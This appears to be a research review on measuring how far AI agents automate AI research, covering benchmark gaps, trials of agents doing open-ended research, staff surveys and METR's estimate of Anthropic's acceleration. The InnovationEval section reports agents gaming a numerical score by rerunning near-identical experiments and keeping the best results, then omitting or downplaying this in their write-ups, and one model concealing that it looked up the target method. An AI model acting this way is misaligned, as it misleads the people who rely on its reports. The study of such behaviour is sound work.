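### Why the gaps persist

Cost is the most obvious reason. METR's NanoGPT attempts cost up to $10,000 each, even though the model they optimized takes less than two minutes to train. Testing whether an agent could look after a frontier training run would require either a real run, where mistakes are very expensive, or a convincing simulation. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the computing power needed for realistic tests as costly at some scales and impractical at others.

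Outsiders also know little about what such a test should contain, because the most important research happens inside companies. Lin and colleagues could recruit researchers willing to share their projects, but a frontier company has strong reasons not to publish its training logs or failed ideas. OpenAI turned its own failures into test questions for OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but outside researchers can't inspect the questions or run their own agents on them.

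Other tasks take too long to score. METR notes that developers may not know how well a new pretraining method works on frontier models until they have spent millions of dollars on computing power. METR chose NanoGPT partly because progress on it is fairly cheap to check, but warns that choosing problems for such practical reasons could overstate how useful agents are.

For some decisions, nobody learns the right answer. A company that abandons a method, for example, doesn't find out what the method would have achieved at a larger scale. ARE-bench avoids this problem by including only requests whose outcome the researchers could check from the session's records. Wang, Lv and colleagues wanted reproducible results, so they avoided AI judges and relied heavily on programs that look for patterns in the agent's answer. They acknowledge that this makes the scoring less robust.

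Companies could remove the secrecy, at least for trusted evaluators, and larger budgets would help with cost. Slow feedback and missing answers would remain, and they affect the decisions that determine how a company uses its computing power.

### Could skill transfer to untested tasks?

These gaps would matter much less if agents that do well on tested tasks also do well on untested ones. Epoch AI's finding that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across seemingly unrelated subjects, gives some reason to expect this. A general ability may explain the correlation, and agents should then improve at untested research tasks too. But companies may instead be collecting training data for each subject separately, which could leave agents behind on tasks that nobody measures.

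Epoch AI has some evidence that models' abilities transfer between tasks. Models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch AI keeps secret, even though companies are unlikely to have trained them on that game. In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents write large software packages from scratch, agents do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones. However, these tasks all have clear answers, and Epoch AI considers it an open question how far abilities carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

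On ARE-bench, models that are better at coding also tend to be better at running and designing experiments. Across its seven models, average Code scores have a correlation of 0.80 with Execution scores and 0.76 with Design scores (calculated from the published averages). The comparison is rough, and there are exceptions, such as Kimi K3, which came third on Code but second to last on Execution.

Even these correlations may be too optimistic as a guide to untested work. One ARE-bench task can contribute to several stages, so a model that misunderstands the request may lose points in all of them. The suite also includes only checkable tasks, whereas many untested tasks are not checkable. With seven models, one unusual model can change the result considerably.

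Forecasters also need to know how far scores on one type of task lag behind scores on another. If agents reach 90% on coding tasks in January and on monitoring tasks in October, the two scores might still be almost perfectly correlated. But a forecast for monitoring based on coding alone would be nine months early.

A company could measure this lag using records of past training runs that it kept out of its models' training data. It would show an agent the records as they originally appeared, then compare the agent's warnings and recommendations with what the engineers did and what happened next. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the lag between coding and monitoring stays constant.

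That still wouldn't show why the two improve together. To find out, the company could give one copy of a model extra training on checkable coding tasks and compare it with an unchanged copy on monitoring. If the copy with extra training did better, that would be good evidence of transfer, because the company would not have trained the model on monitoring.

Decisions about scaling would need a longer test. Before each large experiment, agents and researchers could separately predict whether a method would keep its advantage at the larger scale, and the company could later compare how often each group was right. It would still not learn how the methods it chose not to scale would have performed, and some of its worst mistakes may have been decisions not to scale a method.

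## Trials of open-ended research and research judgment

Several teams have gone further than METR's few judgment tasks by giving agents whole research projects or having models choose between research ideas. AI did badly in some of these trials and beat experienced researchers in others.

### Six days on an unpublished question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, does its own research and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

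Blind peer review, an obvious alternative, is unreliable. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepts. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, breaks down into traits that developers can control by changing the model's weights. The second was about detecting when new data makes a model less accurate, for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector had to work without the correct answers and ignore harmless changes.

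Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of credit for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers gave them five days, then added a sixth because their drafts still scored below the acceptance standard in the agents' own reviews.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

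The engineering went much better. The agents repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. This looks like progress over the results in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), where three of four attempts to generate papers automatically failed during implementation or evaluation.

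Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the agents failed at the rest of the research.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment about what is publishable | Tested ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented the negative results as substantial findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism of the research design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
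| Ineffective backtracking | Adjusted experiments but never restarted a project, even with about 110 hours left |
| Poor awareness of resources | Spent less than half of their credit for model use |
| Instruction drift | Ignored rules about exploration time and paper length that they had acknowledged earlier |

The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers later found many of the flaws that the human graders found, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agent gave the flaws and the minor complaints similar weight. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but because both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether the reviewer can recognize a good one.

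The five failures are probably related. An agent that recognized how far its paper was from publishable would have had a reason to start again and use the rest of its budget. The collaborators disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The set-up may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing.

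To check whether the agent software had caused the failures, the researchers repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the company's coding tool. Sol found a dataset with real changes in it, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise Sol failed in much the same ways, but it managed its budget differently. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly.

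The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. These biases could easily decide a borderline case, but the papers' scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 were not borderline.

The sample size is a bigger problem. Before the trial, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. Agents that succeeded on 30% of such questions would still fail two in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). The trial is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, and the record of how they failed is more useful. The trial also lacked a human control, in which a researcher new to the question would have had the same six days.

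### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's trial used a measured result instead of the graders' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it hasn't seen. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a method that would beat a strong existing one.

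The score is the agent's improvement as a share of SDPO's:

(agent's result − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent that reached 53.5 would get 35%. Sol scored 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from tricks outside the scope of the task. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, Sol's score fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

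In Epoch AI's trial, Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues say they didn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's trial, the result may understate what Anthropic's technology could do.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. This raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. The agents' transcripts show that both recognized the problem and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out.

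Sol had behaved differently in the shadow evaluation, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. Each trial had only one run, so the evidence is weak, but the difference between the tasks may explain the difference in behavior. A numerical target lets an agent see whether it is improving, but the agent can also game it.

By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. The model had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never mentioned it in its own write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several negative results.

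These later runs can't show whether the newer models could have invented the method, because the models already knew it and could score highly from memory alone. Their failures are more informative, since a model that knows the method and still can't match the published result has trouble with implementation or experiments, not just ideas. Epoch AI even gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and it still fell short. This somewhat qualifies the shadow evaluation's encouraging result on engineering, because a model that can run hundreds of experiments without help may still fail to get a delicate training method to work.

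SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and researchers rarely publish ideas that fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might also achieve 0%. The trial shows that agents didn't match one successful human invention, but it doesn't show that they did worse than most researchers would have.

### Choosing between proposals

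Testing research judgment takes fewer resources when the model doesn't have to carry out a project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to predict which proposal an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among revised judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence.

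Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points (√(0.25 ÷ 92) = 5.2%). The researchers tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average. Luck doesn't fully explain Fable 5's score, though, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. More reasoning effort also raised its accuracy from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

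Part of the gap between models and people comes from models misreading the task. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same setting, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far below chance.

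Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. This is some evidence that research judgment does not necessarily improve along with other abilities, but it is limited because all the results depend on the same 92 pairs.

The labels come from researchers who had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus about four minutes of discussion per proposal. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so nobody knows which would have succeeded, and a model with better judgment than the raters would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Because the benchmark uses only clear cases, it tests whether a model can see differences that a researcher finds obvious. Many real funding decisions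 are probably closer to the original pairs, on which the experts barely agreed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) addresses the small sample by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that research communities published in four areas, including machine-learning systems and automated research. It scores the proposals on how well they match the human papers and how varied they are. Models fell well short here too. But matching human choices is an odd way to measure originality, since an excellent idea that nobody has pursued would count as a mismatch.

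### Where AI beat the researchers

Two studies reached much more favourable conclusions about AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Public benchmarks already measured these failures, and the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once without doing much damage to the model's general abilities.

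The agents' best methods reduced the failures on the benchmarks the agents had optimized for. They also reduced them on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents probably hadn't just learned to exploit particular test questions. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best.

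That comparison favours the agents, because they could optimize against the benchmarks while the researchers' methods were one-shot, and because Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used the agents' best results.

Agents also did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas instead of their own. This time, the human ideas benefited from the agents' work too, so an unequal chance to revise can't explain the result. It suggests that good initial ideas matter less when agents can quickly test many ideas against a trustworthy measure. For such problems, a lack of human-level taste might hardly slow agents down. But people had already made some important decisions, including which failures were worth fixing and how to measure them.

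In the second study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs of ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods, came from conference papers. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and combined it with an agent that looked up related papers. They then tested the system on 1,585 other pairs, all published after the underlying model's training data ended.

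In natural language processing, the system picked the better of two ideas 64.4% of the time, beating the 25 human experts recruited for the comparison by a large margin. This accuracy could save a lot of computing power. A company that could test only one idea from each of 100 such pairs would pick the better one about 64 times using the system, compared with about 50 times if it chose at random.

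This result doesn't contradict TASTE, even though both studies involve choosing between two ideas. Wen and colleagues used experimental results as the correct answers and trained their system on thousands of examples. The models in TASTE had no such training and had to predict people's opinions. Experimental results also make larger datasets possible. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs drawn from 724 benchmark leaderboards. No similar source exists for judging whether a research question was worth asking.

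### Clear measures and human effort

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why AI succeeded in some and failed in others.

| Study | Basis of the grade | Feedback during the work | Human comparison | Sample | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Original authors' judgment | Experiments and AI reviews | Projects that took months | 2 questions | Both papers rejected |
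| Owen and Bye | Measured improvement | Experiments | A successful published method | 1 method | 15% of the gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' preferences | None | Ratings after about 10 minutes | 92 pairs | Worse than people |
| Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | Safety benchmarks | Benchmark results | Up to 8 hours' work | 10 failures | Better than people |
| Wen and colleagues | Published results | None, but trained on past pairs | Experts' predictions | 1,585 pairs | Better than people in one field |

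A clear measure of success seems to help, since both studies in which AI beat people had one. But it isn't enough, because Epoch AI's agents had a numerical target and plenty of computing power and still failed.

The requirement for novelty may explain that failure. Epoch AI wanted a new method, so Sol's reliance on earlier work counted against it. The shadow evaluation also required an original contribution, and both of its graders said the agents had built mostly on earlier work. A safety benchmark, by contrast, gives the same credit to any method that works, including one that combines familiar techniques.

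The amount of human effort behind each comparison could explain the results just as well. Agents lost to projects that took months and to a method good enough to publish, but they beat work that people did in a day. TASTE is the exception, because people won after only a few minutes per proposal. However, its correct answers are researchers' opinions, which gives other researchers an advantage that no model has. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving researchers several months and repeated feedback to reduce the same ten safety failures. If agents still won, the clear measure would be the better explanation.

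In most of these studies, leakage of the answers into training data is a small problem in the first round but grows later. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, but one has since become public. SDPO stopped being a fair test of invention within months. These trials need fresh research for each generation of models, so they can't easily produce a long trend like METR's. Baig and colleagues share their benchmark only on request, which should help it stay useful for longer.

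Grader bias can run in either direction. The core team behind the shadow evaluations was sceptical of rapid automation from the start, while Anthropic has a commercial interest in capable agents. Yet Anthropic's Fellows Program produced both the study in which agents beat researchers and the one in which models could barely judge proposals. A better safeguard would be to mix human papers with the agents' papers and hide who wrote each, as METR did with software fixes, but this would require people willing to spend six days on someone else's research question.

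Most of the agents in these trials are no longer the best available. Epoch AI has tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Because Epoch AI is a research organization that doesn't develop frontier models, these results are only indirect evidence of how the newest agents would do in a shadow evaluation.

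Companies may also find it hard to tell when agents fail at open-ended work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. In the trials, experts caught the errors because they had months of experience with the question or checked every result by hand. Few companies would delegate research if it needed that much checking.

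How much this would hold back a frontier company depends on its mix of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined measures. If most of it is the second kind, Anthropic's automated researchers are the better guide to the pace of progress, and two rejected papers are weak evidence about it. The rejected papers matter much more if a few open-ended decisions determine what everyone else works on.

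## Time use, surveys and measured speed inside AI companies

No frontier AI company appears to have published how its researchers divide their time among tasks, so anyone who compares a benchmark suite with AI research has to guess how much weight to give each task. There is more evidence on whether AI has made research faster, although most of it comes from Anthropic.

### How researchers spend their time

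One of the company metrics that Chan and colleagues propose is researcher time allocation, which they nickname "AI-powered Toggl" after a time-tracking app. Software would automatically record how researchers divide their time among research activities, including checking agents' work. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than counting researchers or adding up compute spending, because it requires building the software and dealing with privacy concerns. They suggest that nonprofits could build the software.

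The share of time researchers spend on each kind of work changes as agents take over tasks, so repeated measurements would be more useful than a single one. If checking agents' work rose from 5% to 25% of researchers' time in a year, evaluators would know they needed more tests of the ability to check work.

Software can easily record which program a researcher has open, but not why. Someone who looks at a chart for ten minutes may be analysing a result or deciding whether to stop the project, which are different stages in Epoch AI's list. A lot of thinking also happens away from the computer. Such software would have recorded little of the time the NanoGPT contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas, which was about 500 hours in a year.

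Chan and colleagues also propose regular staff surveys, in which researchers report how they use AI and how much it helps with each category of task. A company could start these sooner and use them to check whether AI helps its safety teams as much as its pre-training teams. But surveys of uplift don't measure each category's share of the work. If researchers say that AI has tripled their coding speed, the effect on their research still depends on how much of it was coding.

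The nearest public figures do not show how staff at AI companies divide their work between tasks such as coding and planning. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) describes a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier.

Anthropic has also released figures on compute. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, safety work received 6% of the company's research compute in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the compute used by AI agents doing research. Anthropic counted work that helped capabilities as much as safety under capabilities, so both shares are low estimates. These are real weights, but they divide research by purpose rather than stage, so they don't measure how much compute goes to, for example, testing ideas before a large training run.

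### Sorting usage logs by task

Records of how staff use agents could fill part of the gap. Anthropic already has a tool, Clio, that analyzes conversations with Claude without requiring employees to read them. Claude summarizes each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then names the groups, leaving out private details, and arranges them under broader headings.

A company could study its researchers' agent sessions in much the same way, but with a fixed list of research tasks instead of groups that emerge from the data. A model would assign each part of a session to a task, such as debugging or analysing results, and estimate how long the researcher was actively involved. Adding up those times would give each task's rough share of the total.

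Anthropic has done similar work on its customers. For its January economic report (Anthropic, 2026), it had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymized transcripts, including how complex each task was and how much autonomy Claude had. In another study, it analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If researchers use it as much, logs of their sessions could cover about half of a 40-hour week.

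The half that logs don't cover probably includes many of the meetings and decisions that benchmarks also miss. Logs can also distort the half they cover, because a researcher who supervises three agents at once produces three hours of sessions in one hour of work.

The results would also depend on how well a model sorts the sessions. Anthropic has compared Claude's ratings with staff ratings for its index of 378 research tasks, which uses Epoch AI's automation scale. Globaia reports that Claude and staff gave the same rating 59% of the time and differed by at most one level 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time, so the 59% is better than it looks. The 97% is less impressive because more than 90% of the work was at levels 3 and 4 by August, so a rater who answered "3" every time would also have come within one level on nearly every task.

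METR has tried using logs to measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, or than with an older model. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to investigate an upper bound on productivity gains.

Estimates of speedup based on transcripts are probably too high because people choose which tasks to give to agents. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes getting an agent to build a dashboard that would take five hours by hand. The agent appears to have made the researcher 15 times as fast. But if the researcher would never have spent five hours on a dashboard, it was worth 20 minutes of their time and perhaps not much more, so the agent didn't save them five hours.

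### What staff say about their own speed

Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest rapidly growing uplift, but they come from different groups who answered different questions. METR's survey of technical workers gives lower figures.

| Who answered | AI they used | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users at Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median of 2 times, mean above 3 times |
| Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos | 4 times |
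| Technical workers surveyed by METR | Various tools | Median of 1.4–2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Anthropic staff, informally | Unreleased models | About 12 times |

A forum thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong gives the Opus 4.5 figures and suggests they may be inflated. The figure of 12 comes from Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its investigation of Anthropic.

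Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a fourfold gain could mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical employees could work four hours for every hour that passed. They would have to be four times as fast at meetings, thinking and writing as well as at coding. The essay calls a gain this large very unlikely. Staff may have been thinking mainly of tasks they gave to Claude. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower than its staff reported, and cited METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

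In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Speed gave the higher number, as METR expected. For instance, an agent may let someone make charts three times as fast, but the value of their work rises by less if nobody needs the extra charts. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, but METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains.

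METR had also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. In May, METR called the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. Such a mistake can matter in a small survey, because if 15 people take part, each accounts for almost 7 percentage points.

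METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI automated research but had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Asking whether Claude can replace a researcher can't reveal this acceleration, because an agent may double a team's speed while everyone on the team remains essential.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing. Such a survey would reduce noise and make small changes visible, but wouldn't stop people from overestimating their own uplift.

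### Eight times as much code

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a large uplift, even though coding is only part of a researcher's job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the uplift from coding agents alone is above two in every model Kwa considers. Others at METR disagree.

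The size of the uplift depends on the share of time spent on each kind of work, and those figures are missing. In one standard economic model, if coding output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work before AI.

| Share of work spent on coding before AI | Research output |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7 times |
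| One third | 2 times |
| One half | 2.8 times |

Owen's interviewees described engineering as time-consuming, so a share of a half is plausible, but it is a guess.

The assumption about the code is also doubtful. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude's code was roughly as good as code written by its staff, but the extra code may still be less useful. Engineers usually write the most valuable programs first, and many of the additional lines may belong to tools they previously didn't consider worth building.

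### An experiment in which everyone uses AI

One way to avoid these problems is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August but later judged the results unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people most willing to work without it are probably those it helps least, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it struggled to time developers who ran several agents at once.

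A new design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

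This measures how much the speedup grew from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the total speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave no speedup, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast.

The ratio also depends on the level of performance chosen as the endpoint. Large gains are usually easier to find at the start of such a task than at the end. If people using Opus 4.6 had made little progress in their last three hours, even a slightly better result would translate into a large time saving. METR could guard against this by reporting the ratio at several levels of performance.

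The task has a goal and a score, like the similar environment in METR's RE-Bench suite. The design could handle less clearly defined work, such as planning an experiment, but METR would then need people to grade the plans. It would also need to judge when two plans were equally good before it could compare the times.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the speed of a whole company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They did about 15 interviews and examined staff surveys and internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

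METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a stated goal and a quick, reliable check of success. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

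That interval covers uncertainty within one method of analysis. Across other reasonable methods, the estimate ranges from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling). The estimate can depend heavily on when the faster period is taken to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an acceleration of either 1.86 or 4.28 for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, depending on the date used.

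Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic was behind in 2025 and then caught up. For example, if the best models from any company gained 20 points in a year and Anthropic went from five points behind to level with them, Anthropic would have gained 25 points even though progress at the leading edge had not accelerated. In that case, 1.4 is the better guide to how fast AI is advancing. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Their earlier scores would then be too high, and 1.4 would understate the acceleration. METR describes both possibilities, but the published data are not enough to tell which is correct.

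### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 1). If progress is 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times the old pace.

The 80% figure is a guess and applies only to the recent acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Trends can steepen without any help from AI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration at Anthropic.

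AI helped mainly by assisting researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

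Cotra argues that AI would have to make researchers perhaps ten times as fast to double overall progress, because progress also depends on compute and new ideas get harder to find. The staff's informal figure of 12 is close to this but only weakly confirms it, since Cotra stresses that the estimate could be substantially too high or too low. The 1.8 in METR's pilot is compatible with both numbers because it compares two recent models on a single task.

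### Redactions and the August estimate

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

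Other researchers can debate the trend in benchmark scores, but not the reasons for crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration, because relevant evidence is redacted. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter, but it would let others test those interpretations.

Anthropic had its own estimate before METR finished. It said publicly in its August Risk Report that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration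 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, but two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Under the policy, as Cotra explains it, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

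Anthropic had reasons to want both a higher and a lower number. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress could attract investors. But its chief executive had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and crossing the company's own threshold would make continued acceleration harder to defend. An outside estimate is useful partly because it is hard to guess which way the company's own figure might be biased.

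### Have the untested tasks held research back?

If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the tasks that benchmarks miss haven't prevented a large speed-up. To improve its models twice as fast, a company has to write code, choose promising methods, keep its clusters working and decide what to scale up. The benchmark index measures the combined result of this work. A serious failure to keep up in any of these areas should have slowed the rise in scores, even if no suite tests that area directly.

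This gives some reassurance to forecasters who rely on coding benchmarks, but people were still doing much of the work that those benchmarks don't test. METR found that AI was assisting researchers, not replacing them. The speed-up therefore shows that people, perhaps with AI's advice, could make enough decisions to support twice the earlier pace. It doesn't show that agents could make those decisions, or that people could keep up at five or ten times the pace. How soon people would fall behind depends on the share of the work that AI can't speed up.

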